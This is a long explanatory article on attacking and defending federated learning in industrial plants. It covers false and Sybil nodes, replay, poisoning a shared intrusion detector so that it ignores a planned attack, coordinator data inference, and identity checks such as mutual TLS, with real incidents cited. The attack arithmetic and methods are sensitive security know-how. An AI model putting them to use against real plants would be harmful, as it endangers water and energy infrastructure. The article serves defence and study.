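# Security of Federated and Edge Learning in Industrial Control: False Nodes, Fraudulent Updates and Data Reconstruction

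## What is federated edge learning, and why would an industrial plant use it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with several owners. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a new shared version and sends it back. "Edge" means that the training runs on computers close to the machines that produce the data. The technique's first commercial use was in smartphone keyboards, where it improved word suggestions without anyone collecting what people typed. Factories, utilities and grid operators have since become interested in using it on data about pumps, turbines and production lines.

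Because the data stay with the participants, whoever runs the server cannot inspect them. A participant may be an impostor, or a real plant may send a fraudulent model update, and even an honest update can reveal part of the data used to compute it. In industry, the damaged model may be the one that warns operators of a break-in or a failing bearing.

Ten water treatment plants run by different utilities might want to share an intrusion detector, a program that monitors a plant's readings and raises an alarm when they stop looking like normal operation. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies a federation of this kind and explains why a single plant has little to build a detector from. Each plant runs within a narrow range of conditions, has few documented incidents and has almost no labelled recordings of attacks. A detector trained at one plant also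 tends to work poorly at another.

### Where the learning runs

Sensors in a treatment plant measure tank levels, flows and pressures, and actuators open valves and drive pumps. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small rugged computers, read the sensors and switch the actuators. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system shows operators the process and lets them change the set-points, the target values that the controllers work to maintain. A database called a historian stores the readings. All of this is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. The stream of readings, actuator states and set-points is the plant's telemetry.

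Engineers commonly draw these systems as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Field devices sit at level 0, controllers at level 1, SCADA at level 2, historians and other site-wide systems at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies. Some modern controllers can run a small finished model. Training one requires stored telemetry and more spare computing power, so a machine near the historian is the natural place to do it.

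*Federated Learning in Industry* (2023), a white paper by Siemens and the Hamburg start-up Katulu, describes roughly this layout. Devices near the production line collect data and run the model, a larger machine at factory level trains it, and a server in the public cloud combines the results. Operators usually keep OT networks apart from office networks and the internet, but joining a federation means opening a regular channel out of the plant and another back in for the new model.

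### One round of training

A model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Intrusion detectors for plants are often autoencoders, neural networks that compress a short window of telemetry and then reconstruct it. If the training data contain only normal operation, the network reconstructs normal windows accurately and unusual ones poorly. A large enough reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

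Training means adjusting the parameters to make the error smaller. For a batch of windows, the computer calculates the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives how steeply the error rises as that parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with the next batch.

In a federation each plant is a node, and the server that combines their work is the coordinator. One round goes as follows:

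1. The coordinator broadcasts the current parameters, $\theta_t$ in round $t$, to all ten plants.
2. Each plant trains this model on its own telemetry and arrives at slightly different parameters, $\theta_{t,i}$ for plant $i$.
3. Each plant sends its update, the difference $\Delta_i = \theta_{t,i} - \theta_t$.
4. The coordinator combines the updates into $\theta_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

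The rounds go on until the shared model settles or the operators decide to stop. For the combining step the basic rule is federated averaging (FedAvg), in which a plant with more data counts for more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, give it as a weighted mean of the nodes' parameters. Adding the weighted mean of the updates to the old parameters comes to the same thing:

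$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\theta_{t,i} = \theta_t + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of plants, $n_i$ is the number of training records at plant $i$, and $N$ is the total over all plants. Suppose three plants take part and one of the model's parameters currently stands at 0.50:

| Plant | Records | Weight | Value after local training | Update | Weight × update |
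|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.07, so the new shared value is 0.57. The coordinator does the same calculation for every other parameter. Plant C has the largest update, but its small weight limits the effect. That weight depends on a record count that nobody outside plant C can check. If its operator reported 10,000 records instead of 1,000, the shared value would be about 0.73.

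In a variant called FedSGD, each node computes one gradient over all its data and sends it to the coordinator, which takes the downhill step. "Update" here means whatever the nodes send in either version.

### Who takes part, and who combines

Ten water plants form a cross-silo federation, which has a small number of large members. Each member is a known organisation with technical staff and a machine that is nearly always on. A utility that trains a forecasting model on its customers' smart meters has a cross-device federation, with thousands of cheap nodes, only some of which are online in a given round. A dishonest plant makes up a tenth of its federation, though its partners know who runs it. One dishonest meter among ten thousand barely shifts the average, but the meters are in other people's buildings, the utility cannot vouch for each of them, and one attacker may control many.

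A single server usually coordinates the training. Li and colleagues describe that server as a communication bottleneck and a single point of failure, since training stops if it goes offline. An intruder on the server can corrupt the model for every member or read the updates as they arrive.

Hierarchical federations put intermediate servers between the nodes and the centre, perhaps one for each grid district. Each server averages its group's updates and sends the result to the centre. The central operator handles fewer messages and receives only group averages, but individual updates are still visible at the intermediate server, and an attacker who breaks into it can falsify the whole district's contribution.

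Peer-to-peer federations have no coordinator. Each plant exchanges parameters with a few neighbours and replaces its own with a weighted mean of theirs and its own. Over many exchanges the plants converge on a common model, though more slowly than with a server. No single machine can bring down the whole federation, but every plant reveals its parameters to other plants, possibly competitors, and there is no central point at which to check contributions.

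Split learning divides a neural network into pieces. Siemens and Katulu describe a similar method, vertical federated learning, for supply chains in which companies hold different measurements of the same product. Each company trains its own layers, and the pieces meet at a "cut layer". Intermediate values for each item cross the company boundary, and gradients come back. A prying partner would therefore have something closer to a single record than to an update that summarizes months of telemetry.

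### What plants use it for

The running example uses federated learning for intrusion detection. *Integration of AI in Cybersecurity* (2026), a survey, describes another such system, EEFED, which pairs the ordinary training network with a second one that evaluates and adjusts the models. The survey reports that EEFED was more accurate than the methods its developers compared it with, and better at detecting unknown attacks. The tests used recordings from two water testbeds: SWaT, a scaled-down treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, and WADI, a distribution network with 127 channels.

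Predictive maintenance estimates when a part will fail, so that staff can replace it in time. In *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026) divided real wear records from computer-controlled cutting machines among simulated participants. The federated model performed nearly as well as one trained on all the data in one place, and significantly better than models that each participant trained alone. In *Wind turbine condition monitoring based on intra- and inter-farm federated learning*, Grataloup, Jonas and Meyer studied the same kind of problem for turbines within one wind farm and across several. Quality inspection looks for defects in products, usually with cameras. Load forecasting predicts electricity demand from meter readings, which utilities collect at intervals ranging from a minute to an hour.

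The most persuasive reason to federate is that fault data is scarce. Well-run machines seldom fail, so the owner of one wind farm may have no recorded example of a given fault, and a newly installed turbine has no history. The interviews in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) support this, since organisations interested in the technique commonly had small datasets and expected a large benefit from access to more data.

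Pooling the raw data would also solve the scarcity, but owners have reasons to refuse. Process data can reveal how a company makes its product. Export controls may cover production data for goods with military uses, and Siemens and Katulu add that even production timestamps can be inside information at a listed company, because they reveal throughput. *FedTR* (2026), which proposes a federated system for visual inspection, says that plants in countries with strict laws on data export and intellectual property can take part in such a system. CISA warns that a central store of operational data would also help an attacker plan damage to a particular process.

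Limited bandwidth is a reason to use federated learning only at some plants. Inspection cameras and high-frequency measurements of motor current produce enormous volumes of data, whereas an update is only as large as the model, however much data went into it. A water plant with fifty slow channels could easily send its telemetry anywhere, so the ten utilities' reasons for using federated learning have to be scarcity and secrecy.

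### Why plants' data are uneven

No two of the ten plants produce the same telemetry. One has newer pumps, another holds its tanks at a different level, and a third serves a holiday town where demand triples in August. A flow that is routine in one plant at three in the morning would be alarming in another. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways in which participants can differ: in their labels (one site has more faults on record), in their features (the same quantity takes different values) and in how much data they have. For shared production, *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Legler, Hegiste and colleagues, 2024) names data quality as another difference.

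Inconsistent data is a bigger problem for factories than for phones. Phones of a given type all record typed text in much the same way, while production lines differ in manufacturer, model and generation, and each site may store its data under a different scheme. Someone has to convert these records to a common format before any averaging can start.

Researchers usually simulate uneven data across sites by dividing one dataset. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) splits one collection of network traffic by protocol among ten simulated industrial sites. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions, in which a lower setting makes them more uneven. The experiment used 0.7 because lower values showed signs of overfitting. Eight of the ten sites take part in each round, to mimic plants being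 temporarily offline. This is a reasonable first approximation, but all the sites' data comes from the same original network. The practitioners interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* often varied only the amount of data and the mix of labels, because they did not know what other differences to expect.

Uneven data reduce accuracy, because the average of ten plants' parameters may suit none of them well. They also make fraud harder to spot because, as Nijsse and colleagues point out, honest updates from dissimilar plants vary widely, so a fraudulent one stands out less.

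### Production, pilots and simulations

Siemens has documented federated learning at its working factories in Amberg and Erlangen, which make industrial controllers and drives. An automated optical inspection checks each circuit board for misplaced components and bad solder joints, but it missed some faults and rejected some good boards. The company already used a model to correct these mistakes, but that model needed adapting to every board variant, line and site. Siemens and Katulu replaced it with a neural network that the two plants trained jointly. In operation, recall, the share of real faults caught, rose from 77% to 95%. The F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms, rose from 84% to 98%.

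These figures come from the supplier and its customer. Both factories belong to one company, so the project did not test whether rivals would trust each other. The factories also gave Katulu their initial datasets so that it could design the first model, which means the data did not stay on site from the start. The project did, however, run on a production line with real boards. Siemens' *General, yet specific* (June 2026) still describes the same two plants and, as in 2023, sites in China are a future step. It also acknowledges that a single global model requires compromises, because line configurations and temperature profiles differ even between Amberg and Erlangen. Siemens has patented a method that shares the parameters for common fault patterns and keeps site-specific ones local. That method was still in the laboratory, with plant trials to follow.

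Pilots are smaller. Karisan, Rittipuakdee and colleagues (2026) installed a system in one university building and report in *Real-Time Federated Learning for Smart Energy Management in an Educational Building* that peak load fell by an average of 6.3%. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services* notes that few researchers had studied whether federated learning is feasible for the power grid itself.

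*Is the future of AI really federated?* (2025), from the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, found few larger, convincing use cases in any sector. It concluded that the software has been shown to work but not yet to be practical. Beckert (2025), whose conference paper underlies that assessment, is more hopeful about manufacturing, where federated learning can solve problems that other privacy technologies cannot. Even there, according to Beckert, it is not yet a ready-to-use product. The obstacles are partly organisational. *Requirements for Using Federated Learning in Manufacturing Supply Chains* (2026) lists requirements such as well-integrated OT and office systems, shared data definitions, and consortia whose members all have a reason to take part.

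Counts of participating sites can mislead, because a site may have the platform installed without having taken part in training. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) gives an example from health care, where RACOON, a German imaging network, had installed its platform at all 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training covered six.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from simulation. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) warns that simulated results may overstate real performance because they leave out unreliable links, mixed hardware and genuine failures. The same caution applies to the water federation that Nijsse and colleagues tested. Its participants hold recordings from different periods at the same testbed, with the same pumps and tanks, so they resemble one another more than ten real utilities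 would.

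## Who could attack such a federation, and from what position?

The harm someone can do to the ten water plants depends largely on where they have access. An eavesdropper on the line between a plant and the coordinator may read updates but can't falsify sensor readings. An intruder in one plant can falsify that plant's contribution but learns about the other nine only through the shared model. Whoever runs the coordinator sees every update. In the table below, a "false node" is any participant that is not what it claims to be, including a real plant's machine under an intruder's control.

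| Position | Access | Knowledge | Likely aim | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Traffic between plants and coordinator | Updates and models if the traffic is unencrypted, otherwise only timing and volume | Espionage, or a way in | Data reconstruction; false node with stolen credentials |
| Intruder in a legitimate node | The training machine, or only the sensors and historian that feed it | Shared model, one plant's telemetry | Blind the detector before an attack | False node; fraudulent update |
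| Dishonest member company | Its own node and data | Shared model, its rivals' business | Save effort, mislead rivals or learn about them | Fraudulent update; extra false nodes; some data reconstruction |
| Supplier or integrator | Remote maintenance and software at several plants | Configurations and passwords of many sites | Often none of its own, but an intruder can borrow its access | All three |
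| Curious coordinator | Every update before averaging | Who sent which update, and when | Learn about members' processes | Data reconstruction |
| Malicious coordinator | The same, plus control over the averaging and the models sent out | The same | Corrupt the model or extract more data | All three |
| User of the finished model | The model's parameters, or only its outputs | No individual updates | Infer training data, or find attacks that the detector misses | Limited data reconstruction |

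### Outsiders, members and suppliers

*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes how an attacker between two devices can collect weights and gradients in transit, especially when the connection is unencrypted. Encrypting the connection and authenticating both ends prevents most of this interception. An outsider who wants to do more must gain access to the federation by stealing a node's keys or enrolling their own machine.

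An intruder who controls a plant's training machine can send any numbers as an update. One who controls only the sensors or the historian has to supply false telemetry, which the uncompromised training software then turns into a bad update. The threat model of *Entente* (2025), a system for organisations that jointly train an intrusion detector on network logs, covers both methods. The attacker may alter updates directly or order compromised machines to make misleading connections during training.

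Nijsse and colleagues assume an attacker who controls three of the ten water plants and knows the full protocol, including the coordinator's checks. The attacker adds recordings of a planned attack to the training data as if they were normal operation. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct them accurately, so the real attack raises no alarm. Degrading the whole model would be a worse plan, because the coordinator would see its test results deteriorate. Security research often makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker has full knowledge, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks.

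A dishonest member can exploit the federation without breaking in. It may be a free rider, which avoids work by training on only a small part of its data or sending random noise, yet still collects the shared model. REMINDER's *Detailed report on vulnerabilities of existing approaches to an array of attacks* (2024), from a European research project, rates the severity of free riding as medium and predicts that it will matter more in small federations. Under FedAvg, a free rider can also overstate its record count, which gives its noise more weight.

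Competitors have other motives. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Next-Generation Underground Mine Safety* (2025) considers mine operators who conspire with the coordinator to bias the shared model in their own favour or to obtain rivals' local models. According to the paper, an attacker might infer details about a mine such as the amount of mineral resources and the number of miners.

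Suppliers could also attack the federation, though they are easy to overlook because they are not members. A company that installs and maintains the training software at all ten plants could alter all ten updates, and so could anyone who broke into that company. Rules that compare the plants' updates with one another would be little help if the same party had falsified them all.

An attacker in the last position steals the finished detector after training. Every plant holds a copy, so the attacker can take it from the worst-defended plant and test attacks against it offline until one raises no alarm. The attacker can also try model inversion, which infers features of the training data from a trained model. REMINDER describes a version that starts from a random input and adjusts it until the model's output matches one the attacker has observed. Models that have memorised their training data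 are the most vulnerable to inversion.

### The coordinator

Researchers distinguish between semi-honest and malicious coordinators. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) defines a semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) coordinator as one that performs its tasks correctly but tries to learn what individual members' models contain. A malicious coordinator may depart from the protocol and conspire with members.

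Imperatrice and Romano (2026), in *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems*, place the curious coordinator in the Purdue model's demilitarized zone, a buffer network between a plant's OT and its business systems. Devices as low as level 1, such as smart inverters, train models and send updates up to the coordinator. The firewalls in between can detect an update but not what could be inferred from it. Encrypted tunnels do not protect the updates from the coordinator, because it is at the receiving end.

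Imperatrice and Romano expect that such a coordinator could infer operating regimes, production cycles, maintenance conditions and process anomalies. This information would be useful for industrial espionage or for planning a physical attack. Their expectation is based on reasoning so far, because they are still building the smart-grid testbed on which they intend to measure the leak.

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower leak. They simulated ten oilfield sites that jointly train a classifier to sort network traffic into normal activity and 14 kinds of attack. A curious coordinator used each site's update to estimate which kinds of traffic the site held. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the truth, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The most over-represented kind at a site was among the coordinator's top three guesses 70% of the time, compared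 with 20% by chance.

The coordinator therefore learns which attacks each site has suffered, which few operators would publish. The method uses the classifier's output layer, which has one value for each kind of traffic. It does not apply directly to the water plants' autoencoder, which has no such layer.

A malicious coordinator can tamper with both the updates it combines and the model it sends out. When combining updates, it can give some members excessive weight, or drop or alter honest members' updates, as *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes. In the attack studied in *No More Guessing* (2026), the server changes the parameters it distributes so that it can extract more information from the updates members send back. The members load those parameters without checking them, as is usual in federated learning.

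Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe a variant in which the coordinator sends different versions of the model to different members in the same round. The differences can expose private information even under secure aggregation, the cryptography that lets a coordinator learn only the sum of the updates. Plants could detect this by comparing the models they received, if they can do so without going through the coordinator.

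Collusion is a bigger concern in a small federation. *Setup Once, Secure Always* allows for the malicious coordinator conspiring with up to $m-2$ of the $m$ members. The limit is not higher because nine of the ten water plants could subtract their own updates from the sum and be left with the tenth plant's. With eight conspirators, they would be left with the sum of two plants' updates. Such a conspiracy is implausible among ten thousand smart meters, but in a federation of three companies, two that side with the coordinator can expose the third's update.

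### Intrusions into real plants

Phone makers distribute security patches automatically, and most owners replace a phone within a few years. But industrial controllers can run for decades, and engineers are reluctant to patch them when that means stopping the process. Many sites are remote and unstaffed, so contractors maintain them over the internet or a mobile network. Bad training can also do more harm than a wrong word suggested by a phone keyboard, because a badly trained detector may not raise an alarm when someone changes the chemical dose at a water plant.

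In November 2023 a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard began breaking into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. According to the FBI and CISA advisory *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated 2024), the group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, including at least 34 belonging to water and wastewater facilities. The controllers were reachable from the internet and had either the factory password or none. The intruders replaced the control program with an empty one and renamed the devices, which made it harder for operators to reconnect.

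None of this involved machine learning, but anyone who can rewrite a controller's program can also falsify the readings it passes to the historian, which a node trains on.

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland at once, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. Each farm had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. Once inside, the attackers used factory passwords to reach the devices that connect a substation to the grid operator, then disabled those devices by loading corrupted software or deleting files. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

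Some of those devices could have verified the digital signature on new software, but nobody had switched the feature on. CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

A second case from the same day came to light in August 2026, when CERT Polska (2026) announced the results of an investigation that had lasted more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how an intruder moved from a wind farm to a heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents:

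1. The intruder entered the wind farm through its firewall and logged in to a cellular router.
2. The router gave access to a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. A configuration error let any device on this network contact any other.
3. The intruder scanned the network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password.
4. Through that controller the intruder reached the plant's OT network and explored it for a week.
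5. On 29 December the intruder stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

The operators recovered quickly, and no customer lost heat or power. While exploring the plant, the intruder also tried to log in to its firewall with a username associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable sites. The attempt failed, but it shows that the intruder was looking for the kind of access a supplier has.

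Much like that mobile network, a federation connects sites under different owners to a common hub. If the hub lets members contact one another, a break-in at the weakest plant can spread to the rest, whether or not the shared model is affected.

Attackers have since begun to automate this kind of work. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI did not identify the victims or attackers, and its warning does not mention industrial controllers. Its advice applies particularly to operators of cloud services and of systems that customers or suppliers can access. A coordinator in the public cloud, as in the design by Siemens and Katulu, fits that description.

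### How many nodes could one attacker control?

Experiments on poisoning, the corruption of a shared model through false data or altered updates, commonly give the attacker a fifth or more of the nodes. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that this is unrealistic for the federations that technology companies run. If a keyboard app ran on a billion phones, an attacker with 25% of the nodes would control 250 million devices. They considered 0.1% a practical ceiling for attackers who can only falsify training data, and 0.01% for those who alter updates directly. Within these limits, even plain averaging of updates held up fairly well. On one image-recognition task with 1,000 nodes, false data from 0.1% of the nodes reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%.

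Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, similarly found that several published attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or obviously damaged the model's ordinary performance when re-tested under more realistic conditions. They also calculated that if the server picks 10 of 100 nodes at random each round, an attacker who wants at least four of its own nodes picked in nearly every round must control 71 of the 100.

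These results offer little reassurance for a federation of ten water plants, because the protection comes mainly from random selection. In the experiment with 1,000 nodes, the server chose 25 per round, so a single malicious node would take part in about one round in 40. All ten plants take part in every round. An attacker who controls just one plant controls 10% of the nodes, 100 times the higher of the two ceilings. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, under plain averaging, learning stops as soon as the server selects one node that sends a sufficiently enlarged malicious update.

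Suppose ten plants have equal weights, and nine honest ones send roughly the same update, $u$. The tenth can cancel their updates by sending $-9u$, which makes the sum roughly zero.

Aljumaily and colleagues show what larger shares do to ten sites under FedAvg. They scored the detector by macro-F1, a version of the F1 score in which every kind of traffic counts equally:

| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
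| Federation with no attacker | 0.706 |
| Each site training alone | 0.536 |
| Federation with two attackers | 0.393 |
| Federation with three attackers | 0.046 |

With two attackers, the sites would have been better off not joining the federation. *XFED* (2026) varied the share of malicious participants from 1% to 30%, and the damage from its proposed attack also grew with that share, in both small and large federations.

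Plain averaging is a fair baseline for these tests because it is what much of the available software provides. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 list no defence against poisoning. But damage this severe is easy to see. A plant that tested each new model before installing it would reject one that scored 0.046. Nijsse and colleagues study a narrower attack that would be harder to notice because it leaves ordinary performance intact.

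Shejwalkar and colleagues make a separate argument about federations of organisations such as banks and hospitals, whose members are bound by contract and have professionally maintained systems. To poison the model, an attacker would have to break into a member's systems and stay there for a long time, whereas the large data breaches in the news were brief and involved only the theft of information. The researchers concluded that direct tampering with updates was impractical in this setting and did not test it. They tested only false data that dishonest customers supply to honest organisations, and found no effect.

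*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) makes the same assumption for organisations that share a threat detector, while *Entente* assumes that some members will be compromised. These assumptions differ on how secure the members are, which none of these papers' experiments measure.

The point about contracts is convincing for dishonest members, because ten utilities know one another and one that sabotaged the rest would risk lawsuits and criminal charges. But contracts do not restrain intruders, and incidents at real plants contradict the rest of the argument. The Unitronics and Polish intruders not only gained access but also changed control programs and device software. They got in through factory passwords and remote logins that professional maintenance should have eliminated. Intruders can also stay for weeks. Nijsse and colleagues cite a Dragos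 figure that ransomware groups spend an average of 42 days inside industrial networks.

A training machine near the historian may be better protected than a controller at an unstaffed substation. CERT Polska reports that at the largest heat and power plant attacked in Poland, security software detected and blocked the destructive program even though the intruder had already obtained privileged accounts.

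Three compromised plants out of ten would be unlikely if break-ins were independent. If each plant had, for illustration, a 5% chance per year of an intrusion deep enough to alter its updates, the chance of at least one such intrusion among the ten plants in a given year would be about 40%, but the chance that three or more plants would be compromised would be only about 1%.

Real break-ins are often connected, however. CERT Polska says that energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords across facilities, so one stolen password may open many of them. The attack on the wind and solar farms reached at least 30 sites on the same day. The number of plants that share a supplier, a password or a network is therefore a better guide to how much of the federation an attacker is likely to control than any percentage from research on phones.

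### Has anyone attacked an industrial federation?

Neither CERT Polska's reports nor the US advisory on Unitronics describes an attack on a federated model. Nijsse and colleagues support their threat model with the Unitronics break-ins and ransomware statistics, not with a case of a poisoned federation.

One likely reason is that there are few targets. The best-documented production federation, at Siemens, has two factories under one owner. Attackers also have simpler options. Someone who can stop a turbine with a factory password doesn't need to spend weeks training a detector to ignore the attempt. That may change as plants block the simpler attacks and rely more on shared detectors.

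A quiet attack might also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because the company has nothing to compare the model with. A curious coordinator leaves even less evidence, since it follows the protocol and analyses the updates on its own machine.

The Polish heat plant shows how hard it can be to recognise even a physical attack. The staff saw the turbine stop and at first blamed a contractor's mistake. The intruder had damaged the controller used as the entry point, and the operators erased more logs when they reset other controllers to restart the plant. CERT Polska identified the cause partly because it knew of the other attacks that day. A detector that had learned to ignore one kind of intrusion would leave investigators with much less evidence. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore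 reasonable evidence that nobody has been openly sabotaging industrial federations, but only weak evidence against espionage or targeted poisoning.

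## How can a false node join, and what can prove a node's identity?

The coordinator of the ten water plants cannot see who is at the other end of a connection. It receives a name, such as "plant 7", and an update, and must decide whether to include that update in the average. An attacker can get a false contribution accepted in four ways, which call for different defences.

An impostor can join under the name of a real plant. If the coordinator doesn't authenticate its nodes, the impostor needs only that name and the server's address. Otherwise it also needs the plant's secret key, which may be in a backup or on the laptop of the contractor who installed the node. The impostor is harder to notice while the real node is offline, because the coordinator then doesn't receive two different updates from the same plant.

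In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and resends it later, without having to forge anything. Castiglione, Loia and colleagues (2026) point out in *PQ-FLCom* that old updates can make a shared model regress. For example, if an attacker resent plant 7's round 3 update in round 40, it would correct errors that the model no longer has.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers and controls several fake participants. Three fictitious treatment plants, for example, would each receive the shared model and contribute an update to the average.

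An attacker can also take over a genuine node. The coordinator's identity checks can stop impostors, replays and Sybil nodes, but an intruder on plant 7's training machine uses the plant's own valid credentials, so the update passes these checks.

### How many Sybil nodes outnumber ten plants?

Suppose $S$ Sybil nodes join the ten honest plants and each claims an average number of records. FedAvg then gives the attacker $S/(10+S)$ of the total weight. The last column of the table shows what each Sybil node would have to send to cancel the honest plants' updates, if all ten plants send roughly the same update, $u$.

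| Sybil nodes | All participants | Attacker's share | Update needed from each Sybil node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9% | $-10u$ |
| 2 | 12 | 17% | $-5u$ |
| 5 | 15 | 33% | $-2u$ |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | $-u$ |
| 15 | 25 | 60% | $-0.67u$ |

The eleventh Sybil node gives the attacker a majority. Extra nodes also make the attack harder to spot. Ten false nodes can each send an update of normal size, whereas a single node would have to send one ten times as large to have the same effect, which a simple size limit would catch.

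Under plain FedAvg, the attacker doesn't strictly need Sybil nodes, because a single node can claim as many records as the ten plants together and receive half the weight. Sybil nodes become useful once the coordinator stops weighting updates by reported record counts, or replaces the mean with a rule such as the median, which follows the majority. Such rules work only if most participants are honest, and an attacker who can add participants at will can outnumber the honest ones.

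An attacker can manufacture the convincing data that a Sybil node would seem to need, as Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. They simulated 50 participants that jointly trained an image classifier. The attacker controlled 20 of them and gave each one five Sybil nodes, so 120 of the resulting 150 participants were false or compromised. The attacker aimed to make the model mistake one kind of image for another, such as a handwritten 1 for a 7, without changing how it classified everything else.

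The compromised participants first used their own images to work out what a model with this flaw would look like. Each then took 32 genuine pictures of a 7 and altered them until ordinary training on them would push the shared model towards the flawed one. The Sybil nodes trained on the altered pictures and sent in the results during the last 50 rounds. Even when the participants' data were very uneven, the final model made the intended mistake on 92% of the targeted images of handwritten digits, 80% of those of clothing and 64% of those in a set of small colour photographs.

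The attacker controlled 80% of the participants, so some success was to be expected, and Zhu and colleagues tested no defence. The attack also depended on real data. Compromising more genuine participants helped more than giving each of them extra Sybil nodes, because the attacker computed the flawed model from the genuine participants' images. But the study does show that a Sybil "plant" needs no pumps or sensors. An attacker with telemetry from a few real plants could try to fabricate the other participants, although the study used only images.

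### Enrolment, signatures and mutual TLS

A node usually proves its identity with a pair of keys, which are two very large, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature matches the message, but can't produce a new signature. A certificate is a short document that links a public key to a name. A certificate authority, which the participants have agreed to trust, signs the certificate.

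TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, uses certificates to authenticate and encrypt a connection. A web browser checks the certificate of the site it visits, but the site doesn't ask the browser for one. A federation needs mutual TLS, in which both ends prove who they are. Plant 7 could join like this:

1. A technician at the plant generates a key pair on the training machine. The private key never leaves it.
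2. The technician sends the public key and the plant's name to the federation's administrator as a certificate request.
3. The administrator confirms through another channel, such as a call to a known number at the utility, that the request is genuine. The administrator then signs a certificate for plant 7.
4. When the node connects, the coordinator presents its own certificate and signs data from this particular connection with its private key. The node verifies both.
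5. The node does the same in return. The two machines then agree on temporary keys that encrypt the session and reveal any tampering.
6. After training, the node signs its update. The coordinator verifies the signature before it includes the update in the average.

The phone call in step 3 does the most to keep out Sybil nodes, although it involves no cryptography. If the administrator approves every request that looks plausible, eleven fictitious utilities will all receive valid certificates. Ten real utilities are easy to check because a regulator has licensed them and their staff know one another. For ten thousand smart meters, the utility would instead have to install keys before delivery and record where each meter went.

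Frameworks handle these steps differently. OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* describes how the certificate authority issues a token that is valid for 24 hours. Someone copies the token to the new node over a secure channel. The node uses it to identify itself to the authority and receives a signed certificate. The short lifetime limits the damage if the token leaks, but anyone who intercepts it while it is valid could try to enrol before the intended node does.

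Castiglione and colleagues tested how much signatures help by simulating an attacker on the network who intercepted the updates of 30% of the clients, reversed their direction and multiplied them by five. The model had to sort images into 200 categories. Without signatures, its accuracy after 100 rounds was 0.31%, worse than guessing. With signatures, the server recognised and discarded every altered update, and accuracy reached about 75%. The attacker had no private keys. Castiglione and colleagues also assume that the server obtained the right public keys at the start, and leave attacks by genuine clients to other defences.

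A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, because a message recorded in round 3 still has a valid signature in round 40. So along with the update, the node has to sign something that changes each round. This could be the round number, the time or a nonce (a random number that the coordinator issues for a single use). Timestamps are convenient because the node can create one without contacting the coordinator, but they require an accurate clock at each plant. If a node's clock drifts by several minutes, the coordinator may reject its genuine updates as old.

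### How two common frameworks check their nodes

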